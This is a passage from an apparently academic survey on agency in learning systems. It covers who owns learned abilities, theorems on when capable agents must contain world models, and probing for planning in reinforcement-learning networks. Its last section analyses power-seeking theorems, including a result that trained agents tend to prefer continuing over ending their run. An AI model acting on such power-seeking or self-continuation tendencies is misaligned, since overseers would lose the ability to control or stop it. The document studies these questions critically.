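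Manipulation is a harder problem because it can work through learning. Suppose an intruder secretly takes over the rewards and, for several hundred rounds, rewards the defender only for going right. The defender learns to leave the left-hand door open. It acquired this habit from its own experience, through its own learning rule, yet the intruder seems to be in control. Räz says we can most easily judge that an agent lacks control when someone else has it, which makes this case especially awkward for the thesis.

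Similar cases have long appeared in debates about human freedom. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines brainwashers who secretly give a philosopher called Beth the values of her more industrious colleague Ann. A historical account can explain why Beth's new values are not her own, since she did not acquire them as Ann did. Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) describes a man whose community rigorously trained him to reason in a largely selfish way when he was a child too young to resist. The man later commits a murder, and Pereboom argues that he is no more responsible than someone whose brain neuroscientists manipulate directly. A historical account is less help here, because the man did learn to think as he does.

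Fischer and Ravizza can ask whether the man took responsibility for his way of thinking, and on what evidence, but the defender in the invasion game cannot take responsibility in this way. Räz says that an agent must learn "in the right kind of way", but this condition concerns whether the mechanism can change, not who arranges the rewards.

A defender of the thesis could instead appeal to what the agent can do next. If the agent keeps learning after the intruder leaves, new rewards will gradually replace the habit, and faster if the agent forgets. The manipulation then becomes another past influence that the agent can overcome. This reply is reasonable, but it makes ownership depend partly on the agent's present ability to revise what it has learned. It also does not apply to a policy that someone manipulates and then freezes.

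### Innate and copied abilities

An orb-weaving spider can build a web without having seen one. On Räz's account, the spider does not own the mechanism behind its first web, so building that web is not an action. Räz accepts a similar conclusion about newborn humans, but many people would find it odd to say that a simple program that has learned the meaning of two arrows can act, while a spider building its first web is not acting.

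One reply is that evolution did the learning, much as the causal test for agency can count a system together with the process that created it. But the spider's ancestors did the evolving, so this reply drops the requirement that an individual acquire its own control. Another reply is that an innate ability gradually becomes the animal's own as experience changes it. This fits projective simulation well, since Briegel and De las Cuevas describe the starting weights as a sort of innate connection, to which rewards add. On this view, if a spider changed its web design after catching nothing, part of its building ability would be its own.

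Müller and Briegel count innate reflexes such as blinking and the knee-jerk as mere behaviour, but they allow a free agent to have many reflexes as long as it is not limited to them. A spider could therefore be an agent on their account even if some of what it does is not an action.

Copies separate an ability from its history more completely. Suppose engineers train a defender until its weights for the left arrow are 9 and 1, then copy all its weights to a second machine. An engineer who has never seen either machine types the same numbers into a third by chance. Although only the first machine has been trained, all three respond to arrows with the same probabilities, and if they have the same learning rule, they will learn from new rewards in the same way.

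The philosopher Donald Davidson described a human version in 1987. Lightning destroys a man in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. Davidson held that the replica would have no thoughts, because its states would lack the right history. Critics find this hard to accept, since the replica would walk home and talk to the man's friends exactly as he would have.

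Companies commonly run many copies of a trained network on machines that took no part in its training. If only the machine that did the learning could own the resulting abilities, none of these copies would own theirs. It seems better to attribute the learning history to the weights, wherever they are stored. The second machine then inherits the first one's history, and only the third lacks it. But this makes the owner a pattern that can exist in many places at once, and each copy that continues to learn will acquire its own history.

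The difference in origin fades in copies that learn and forget, but it is permanent if the weights never change. At a forgetting rate of 0.02, about 2% of a machine's initial extra weight remains after 200 rounds, and any other extra weight it has by then comes from its own experience. Even the machine with the typed-in numbers would then own most of its mechanism by Räz's standard.

### What this implies for a frozen policy

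Räz mainly compares a defender that has learned and can still learn with defenders that never could learn, so the comparison does not separate the effect of an agent's history from the effect of its present abilities. To separate them, we can imagine four defenders that never forget and that all have weights of 9 and 1 when the arrows reverse.

| Where the weights came from | Can they still change? | Success just after the reversal | Success in the long run |
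|---|---|---|---|
| The defender's own learning | Yes | 10% | Approaches 100% |
| The defender's own learning | No | 10% | 10% |
| An engineer | Yes | 10% | Approaches 100% |
| An engineer | No | 10% | 10% |

The results depend only on whether the weights can change, so no behavioural test could reveal which defenders own their responses according to a historical account. Proponents of such an account must give another reason to care about the difference, as Fischer and Ravizza do by connecting it to moral responsibility.

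Räz's views support two verdicts on the second defender, which is a frozen policy. His main thesis concerns how an agent acquires control, so a defender that learned its responses could still own them after it stops learning. But Räz also requires that a real learning agent's mechanism be able to change through interaction with its environment, and a frozen mechanism cannot. The first verdict seems better for abilities already acquired, because someone who lost the capacity to learn would not lose ownership of everything they had learned.

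Müller and Briegel distinguish a rigid learned habit from a built-in reflex because the habit grew out of actions that were not rigid. This favours the frozen policy over the hard-wired defender. However, they also require a free agent to adapt over time. A frozen policy that chooses randomly among its responses may vary its behaviour, but without a memory of what happened it cannot adapt, so by their account it is not a free agent. If only an agent's present organisation matters, the second and fourth defenders have the same status.

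Trained neural networks are harder to classify because the network may not have done the learning. In projective simulation, the rule that updates the weights is part of the agent, but engineers usually train a neural network with a separate algorithm that they leave out of the released policy. If the agent is only the weights, something else adjusted it, as with the hard-wired defender. Yet the engineers did not choose the individual weights and could not have written them by hand, so the weights do not reflect their decisions the way the hard-wired links do. If the agent includes the training process, then the agent did the learning, but the released policy is only part of that agent.

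The answer can also differ between the abilities of a single system. Suppose a coding assistant discovers that a command has been renamed and records the new name in its notes. If the notes are part of the agent, the assistant has a good claim by Räz's standard to own its use of that command, even if it remains disputed whether it owns the programming skill in its frozen weights.

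## Inferring what a capable agent has learned about its world

A thermostat can hold a room at 19 degrees without any record of how heat moves through the walls, but a robot that can carry out almost any errand in a building seems to need to know its way around. Several theorems make this intuition precise by deriving, from what a system can do, whether it must have a *world model*, meaning information from which someone could predict the consequences of actions in its environment. The older theorems concern regulation, while the newer ones concern the broader ability to reach many different goals.

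### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Their regulator responds to the state of the system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

Suppose a regulator has two responses to cold weather, one that brings the room to 19 degrees and one that brings it to 21. If it gives the first response 80% of the time, the entropy of the temperature is 0.72 bits. If it gives that response 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The best regulators therefore never mix responses that lead to different outcomes. Some of them may still choose at random between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set these aside as unnecessarily complex. The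 remaining regulators respond according to a fixed function of the system's state, which Conant and Ashby call a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only some good regulators.

A fixed function can contain no information. Suppose a well-insulated room stays at 19 degrees in any weather as long as its heater is on. The best policy is to leave the heater on always. This policy is a fixed function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather, even though it gives the same response to snow and sunshine. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model. The theorem also has little to do with goals, since a heater that always kept the room at 5 degrees would make the outcome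 just as predictable.

A related result in control theory, the *internal model principle*, says that under suitable assumptions, a controller that can cancel a class of disturbances contains a model of whatever causes them. Suppose the outdoor temperature follows the same cycle every day and a controller keeps a greenhouse at a constant temperature. The controller can't infer the time of day from the constant indoor temperature, yet its heating has to follow the daily cycle, so something inside it must repeat the same cycle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a simpler system whose changes match those of the original. The controller's internal cycle is such a model of the weather, because it leaves out clouds and wind but advances in step with the time of day.

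Here "model" means more than it does in Conant and Ashby's theorem, but the assumptions are strong. The controller must have no effect on the source of the disturbances, and it must eventually succeed from every starting state. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the standard assumptions hard to justify at all.

### Beliefs that an observer can always attribute

Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator, at least among deterministic systems. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a set that the agent and environment never leave once in it.

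Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, a thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is below 19 degrees and off otherwise. Temperatures from 18 to 20 degrees are acceptable. If the heater starts on at 18 or 19, or off at 19 or 20, the temperature stays in the acceptable range forever.

An observer can turn this set of combinations into beliefs. The thermostat believes that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees when the heater is on, and at 19 or 20 when it is off. These beliefs change as they should. A step of heating takes a room at 18 or 19 degrees to 19 or 20, which is what the thermostat believes once the heater is off. After a step of cooling, a reading below 19 means the room must be at 18, but the thermostat's new state represents only the belief "18 or 19". The theorem allows this because an agent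 may forget information it doesn't need. Unlike the interpretation maps described earlier, these beliefs list what is possible without assigning probabilities.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way and those beliefs always imply that its situation is acceptable. The result also covers systems that regulate themselves, so an animal that keeps its body temperature steady has, in this sense, a model of its surroundings.

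The observer still has choices to make, such as which set of states to use. The thermostat system also never leaves a smaller set with just two states, heater on at 18 degrees and heater off at 19. An observer who used this smaller set would describe the thermostat as certain of the temperature at every step.

The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the door is within a set of positions it will never leave. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, but they do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. Because a model can be this trivial, successful regulation is weak evidence that a system has learned anything. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model.

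### Agents that can reach many goals

A heater that is always on does one job perfectly, but it would fail if someone asked for a different temperature each day. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs an internal model of its world if it reaches a wide enough range of goals. For such agents, this refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

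The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal, and chooses its actions by a deterministic policy.

The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the number of items in a sequence is its *depth*, n. If an item has to happen at the next step and does not, the whole sequence fails. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

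An agent's *failure rate*, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall below the best possible chance. With a failure rate of 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best policy would reach 80% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can consult such an agent's policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If the true probability of a transition is p, the error of the estimate is at most

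√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would also have to encode the probability to within about 0.07 if it maintained that rate up to a depth of 901.

### Reading a probability from either-or choices

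The proof gives a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push, and then close it and try again. The questioner sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can begin by pushing, and then at most k of its next 100 pushes must open the door, or it can begin by waiting, and then more than k of them must. The first action only shows which alternative the robot has chosen and doesn't count as one of the 100 trials.

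There is no time limit, so the robot can always get back to the closed door and push again. Its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 98% | Wait |
| 29 | 46% | 54% | Wait |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | Push |
| 40 | 99% | 1% | Push |

A perfect agent switches from waiting to pushing at k = 30, and dividing by 100 gives the door's probability, 0.3. An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative when the two are nearly equal. With a failure rate of 0.1, it must still switch at 30 in this example. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 28 to 32, so the estimate would be off by at most 0.02. A sequence of 100 trials has a depth of 201, because each trial takes two items and the first action takes one. At that depth and a failure rate of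 0.5, the general bound is 0.065, which is looser because the same formula covers every probability and failure rate.

The questioner only needs to see the robot's first action, rather than watch it push a door 100 times. If each question halved the range of possible values of k, the questioner would find the switching point in about seven questions. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the full set of transition probabilities.

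The method can miss rare events. If the door jams once in a thousand pushes, the error bound at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of a jam. An agent could therefore meet the standard without having learned that the door ever jams.

An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a world model. Suppose an agent can light a lamp by pulling either of two levers, and it always pulls the left one. This policy is optimal if the left lever works 90% of the time and the right one 20%, but it is also optimal if both work half the time, or almost never. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such immediate goals puts no limit on any transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is at least as good as the others, whereas longer goals require it to compare repeated successes with repeated failures.

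### Recovering a model in an experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler set of questions in a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results per action. In each question, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the sticky door opens with probability 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). An agent that makes both choices correctly has shown that the probability of the door opening is between 0.28 and 0.32.

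The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps in the environment. With questions up to depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 after 500 steps and 0.034 after 10,000. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, since all of them failed completely on some goals. The method still worked because they did well on average.

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 only reduced the error of the best-trained agents from 0.034 to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents, not the method. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries leaves an average error of about 0.03. The questions apparently recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

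These agents were also an easy case because each planned with an explicit model of the environment, though the recovery algorithm saw only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the questions can recover a model that is already there. It is not evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model has one.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof requires a deterministic agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that always chooses between the two alternatives by coin toss succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Below that limit, the questioner looks for the point at which pushing becomes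 more likely than waiting. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent only needs to be good at simple goals with two alternatives, such as one success or four failures in a row. The error then shrinks as 1/n, ignoring a logarithmic factor, while the original general bound shrinks as 1/√n.

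The same theorem holds for agents that cannot see the state directly, even if every state looks the same to them. Such an agent cannot tell whether it is at the door, but the goals have no time limit, so it can move at random and will eventually push the door 100 times. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it has to judge which alternative is more likely.

This extension shows that the proof has little to do with navigation. An agent that could see nothing and moved at random could pass every test in the proof if it knew the probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to succeed quickly. The result also depends on defining goals by the true states. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

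### Guarantees for single transitions

A more serious limitation is that few agents keep a low failure rate on long goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for a deterministic agent that is not optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone. Intuitively, this is because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 1% worse than the best policy at some step will do 63% worse on a goal that repeats the step 100 times, and 99% worse on one that repeats it 500 times. The guarantee that a mediocre agent yields an accurate model at great depth therefore applies to few real agents.

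Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in a fixed number of trials. If its failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, they can bound the error for that transition however badly the agent does elsewhere. For a transition probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.01 and 100 trials, their bound is 0.008, while the general theorem gives 0.05. However, part of their bound depends only on the failure rate, so extra trials do not reduce that part. With a failure rate of 0.1 and 1,000 trials, the general theorem gives a tighter bound than theirs, 0.017 compared with 0.032.

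In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues first placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test. This agent, too, planned with an explicit model, and it fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent often got stuck in loops.

To certify a transition, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The tester can therefore use the method to check an agent against a simulator or past data, but not to learn something that only the agent knows. Lu and colleagues show why some outside check is necessary. Suppose the door opens 60% of the time and a robot chooses "at most 30 openings in 100". The robot will almost certainly fail, though the same choice would be excellent if the door opened 10% of the time. An observer who assumed that the robot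 was competent would infer the wrong probability. An observer also cannot tell from the choice alone whether the robot was mistaken about the door or chose badly.

### What an agent's memory must contain

These theorems assume one fixed environment, but an agent may have to infer from experience which of several environments it is in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent must usually have different memories when it reaches that state. If the agent chooses correctly 90% of the time in each environment, its memory is enough to identify the environment at least 90% of the time.

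A further theorem shows that if the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a suitable range of test goals, it also contains an approximate model of what the actions will do next. This is nearly true by definition, because the value of each test goal is the average of some function of the next state, and knowing enough of these averages is the same as knowing the probabilities of the next states.

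The experiment used a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent's goal was to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" actions were secretly swapped. A network without memory succeeded 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it often wandered at the fork instead of choosing an arm. A network given its last three steps and actions succeeded 88% of the time, and recurrent networks, which also have memory, succeeded 75–78% of the time.

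Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect the swap from each network's internal activity. At the first arrival at the fork, its accuracy was at chance, since nothing in the corridor reveals the swap. When the agents returned after trying an arm, the classifier was right 97–100% of the time for the recurrent networks, which have memory, and 50% of the time for the network without memory. The recurrent networks' activity also helped to predict the next square at the fork. The better of the two gave an error of 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result.

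The experiment illustrates the idea better than it tests the theorem. An agent that has to try a button to discover the swap cannot come as close to optimal as the theorem requires, because it is compared with an agent that already knows about the swap. Training must also have been difficult for reasons other than memory, since a recurrent network that received the answer from the start still succeeded only 78% of the time.

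### Robustness to change requires causal knowledge

An agent that can reach any goal in one environment may still fail when someone changes how that environment works. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps performing well under a large set of such changes.

A forecaster that has only watched a house with a working thermostat will expect a room to be cold when its heater is on, even if someone is holding the switch on by hand. Suppose that holding the switch on makes the room warm with probability 0.3. An experimenter tells the forecaster that someone will warm the room by other means with probability q, and will otherwise only hold the switch on. The room will then be warm with probability q + 0.3(1 − q). A forecaster that knows what the heater does will change its forecast from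 cold to warm when this probability passes 0.5, at a q of about 0.29. The experimenter can calculate the 0.3 from the value of q at which the forecast changes.

Richens and Everitt use many mixtures of this kind to recover both the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's score. If the agent is optimal under every mixture, the recovered model is exact for almost all decision problems. If the agent has small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to that regret, and the model may omit the weakest causal links. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

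Their theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as forecasts, so it leaves out most of what we would call control. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed, which is rarely true in practice.

An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to reach many goals in a fixed one. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. To reach any goal in a fixed environment, a robot needs to know how often this happens, but not whether the lamp switches on the fan or the fan switches on the lamp. It would need to know which switches on the other if someone might disconnect one of them. Richens and colleagues point out that this usually cannot be inferred from the transition probabilities alone.

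### Whether the agent uses the model

These results show what someone could recover from an agent's choices or memory, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose we wrote down the robot's first action for every possible goal in a table. The same questions would recover the door's probability from the table, although the table only stores answers and does no planning. Richens and colleagues accept this point. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains.

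This weakens one of Richens and colleagues' conclusions, that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent without building an explicit model of the environment. The theorem allows such training, but implies that if the training produces an agent that is good at enough goals, its policy will encode a model anyway. Richens and colleagues have a stronger case when they argue that no agent can guarantee good performance on long goals in an environment too complicated for it to learn.

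The recovered model can also differ from what the agent believes. The theorem bounds the error relative to the real environment because it assumes that the agent performs well there. If we assume instead that the agent chooses well by the standards of its own model, the same questions recover that model, accurate or not. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to find out.

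Researchers have to look inside an agent to learn whether it uses a model. Probes can sometimes find knowledge that does not show in the agent's choices, for instance when it knows its environment but plans badly. They can also find information that has no effect on behaviour, as the edits by Arghal and colleagues suggested. Better evidence comes from changing an internal representation and checking whether the agent acts as if the world or its plan had changed.

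In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned by model-free training to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve, and planning ahead helps. The researchers trained simple probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a plan for many moves ahead.

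When Bush and colleagues edited the network's activity to represent a different route, the network often took that route. The plans also improved when the network had extra time to compute before it moved, and this benefit emerged at about the same stage of training as the plans. Its method resembled a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once.

Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from such edits can become circular, because an agent that responds sensibly to changes in its representations must already have a causal model. Bush and colleagues avoid this problem because they observed the sensible response instead of assuming it. Their result is good evidence that a network can learn to plan without an explicit model or built-in search. But it comes from one type of network and a puzzle with fixed, simple rules. The probes read out intended moves and their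 effects on the boxes, so they do not show that the network could predict the result of every action in every position.

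## Predicting what a trained agent will try to control

An agent with a good model of its world can work out what it controls, in the sense of what its actions influence, but it will not use all of that influence. A robot that could flip every light switch in a building will leave them alone if flipping them doesn't help with its errands. The problem is to predict which influence a trained agent will use. If we know what the agent is optimising, we can trace how its actions affect that quantity. If we don't, we can ask which influence it would use under most possible goals, but it is much harder to say what the answer implies about a real system.

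### Incentives in a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph in which some nodes are decisions and others are utilities, the quantities the agent tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. An influence diagram takes a system's decisions and goals as given, whereas mechanised causal graphs help to discover them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams with a single decision to identify the variables that an optimal agent would benefit from influencing.

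One of their examples is a system that recommends a series of posts to a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. Suppose the system can show 100 balanced posts or 100 polarising ones, with these results:

| Posts | Clicks if the user's opinions stayed the same | Clicks with the opinions the posts produce |
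|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | 30 |
| Polarising | 20 | 50 |

The optimal system shows polarising posts and gets 50 clicks. If the user saw the same posts but held the opinions that balanced posts would have produced, the system would get 20 clicks. The system therefore benefits from polarising posts only because they change the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

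E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the total utility, and X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had made a different decision d. Everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. In the example, only the user's later opinions and the clicks lie on such a chain. The system would also benefit from choosing the user's original opinions, but its posts come too late to affect them. A chain shows only that an incentive is possible. If polarised users clicked no more often than others, the diagram would look the same but the system would have no reason to polarise anyone.

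Designers can remove the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Polarising posts then earn 20 and balanced posts 30, so the system shows balanced posts. The user's later opinions no longer affect the reward. This works only if the predictions reflect the user's original preferences. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

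The redesigned system can still change people's opinions. If the original user would have clicked on 35 of the polarising posts, the system would show those posts, and the user would become polarised as a side effect. The definition excludes side effects by design, so designers who want to protect users' opinions need to check for such effects separately.

The diagrams can also show which variables an optimal decision must respond to. In another of the paper's examples, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, so the best predictions respond to race even though the system never observes it. If the university withholds the school from the system, the best predictions need not respond to race.

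These results need very little information, only the arrows in a diagram, so they cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. Drawing the arrows also requires knowing the causal relationships, and the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

### Why most rewards favour open options

When the reward is unknown, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* considers all the rewards an agent might have in a given environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a small example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In Pac-Man, the player can go left, where a ghost ends the game, or right, to choose between a cherry and an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

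| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. It is still best two thirds of the time if we draw the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best. With nine outcomes on the right and one on the left, going right would be best 90% of the time.

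*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines the power of a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the value of the best policy from that state, R(s) is the reward for being there now, γ is the discount factor and E averages over possible rewards. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

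The theorem about optimal policies covers every way of reassigning a reward function's values to the states, so it does not depend on any particular distribution. If the options after one move include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first move as the second. This condition is demanding for an agent that values the near future more than the distant future, because the two sets of options must match step by step. It is easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, because only the states where it ends up matter. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one inescapable state if it could reach others.

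The average-reward result covers where agents end up but not the route they take. A robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room may still pause there. The paper gives an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

### What the two thirds measures

The two thirds in the Pac-Man example is a share of possible rewards. If designers reward the player only for meeting the ghost, an optimal player goes left every time. To treat the share as a probability for a particular agent, we would have to assume that its reward came from a process that treats all outcomes alike. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that designers try to choose good rewards, but adds that rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

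The theorem also applies only to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, which the agent can observe. A training run uses one reward function and one algorithm, and may produce a policy that is far from optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes the results as tendencies across objectives, not facts about any fixed agent.

The share also depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing an agent's single end state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and that differ only in harmless ways, such as how the agent counts sheep. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who meets the ghost might be able to choose among ten closing pictures. Going left would then lead to ten possible outcomes and going right to two, so going left would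 be best in 10 of 12 cases on average.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive options. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could make them harmless by adding meaningless states. If agents would instead treat the pictures as equivalent, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. The second is more plausible. The theorem holds for whatever states a modeller lists, but anyone using it to forecast behaviour must also justify the choice of states.

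### Training as a decision rule

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and called it *retargetable* if rearranging the parameter can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. If every parameter that leads to the first set has n rearrangements that lead to the second, and no two of these rearrangements are the same, then at least n times as many parameters lead to the second set. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

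A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, but one that picks among the three outcomes at random trivially satisfies the definition. The random rule reaches the fruit two thirds of the time regardless of the rewards, so a tendency towards larger sets of outcomes is not evidence that a system wants power or anything else.

A training process is a decision rule too, since it takes a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward for items elsewhere doesn't change what it learns. An algorithm that explores further can learn to fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from another, depending on which gives more reward.

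Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that more capable agents will therefore tend to seek power under most rewards. The claim about training methods is plausible, because a method that can teach only one task is not very useful. But the same flexibility also helps designers who want an agent that stays in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The argument counts all rewards equally, so it does not show which rewards developers will choose or how well they will choose them.

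### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. They call these the *training-compatible goal set*. They put the agent in a new situation, where one action ends its run and the others lead to states it has never visited. Its training did not involve any of these states, so swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

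Suppose that under one such goal, ending the run earns 5 once, while repeatedly returning to another state earns 1 per visit, for a discounted total of 3. Ending the run is better. If we swap the two rewards, ending the run earns 1 and returning earns a discounted total of 15, so continuing is better. Every goal that favours ending the run therefore has a counterpart that favours continuing. If the agent can keep returning to any of n such states, each goal that favours ending the run has n counterparts, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour continuing. That is at least half the goals when n is 1 and at least 90% when n is 9.

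The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that it gives enough weight to the future, and that it cannot return to any state it saw in training. It also assumes that no reward is negative. If the agent lost a point at every step, like the maze runner described earlier, ending the run could easily be the best choice.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, which lets them conclude that a trained agent will probably continue. *The Veto Variable* points out that this replaces one idealisation with another. The agent no longer has to be optimal for a random reward, but its goal is still drawn at random from a list.

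### When power is hard to compare

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead of MDPs. Each branch gives the agent a set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it could bring about by its later choices. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility but that we know almost nothing about its goals. We treat all outcomes alike and rule out no utility function except one that is indifferent among all outcomes.

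Such an agent is more likely to choose one branch over another if it offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. If its set of lotteries extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Staying in existence, gathering information and acquiring money can all enlarge the set of available lotteries in these ways, at least under idealised conditions.

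Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what these agents will do. For example, an agent might choose between two branches that each lead to the same three possible outcomes. On the first branch, it can rule out one outcome and leave the other two equally likely. On the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 60% and leave the others at 20% each. An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets 1 from the first branch and 0.8 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 gets 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. We therefore cannot say which branch gives an agent the more useful kind of power without knowing how many of the outcomes it values.

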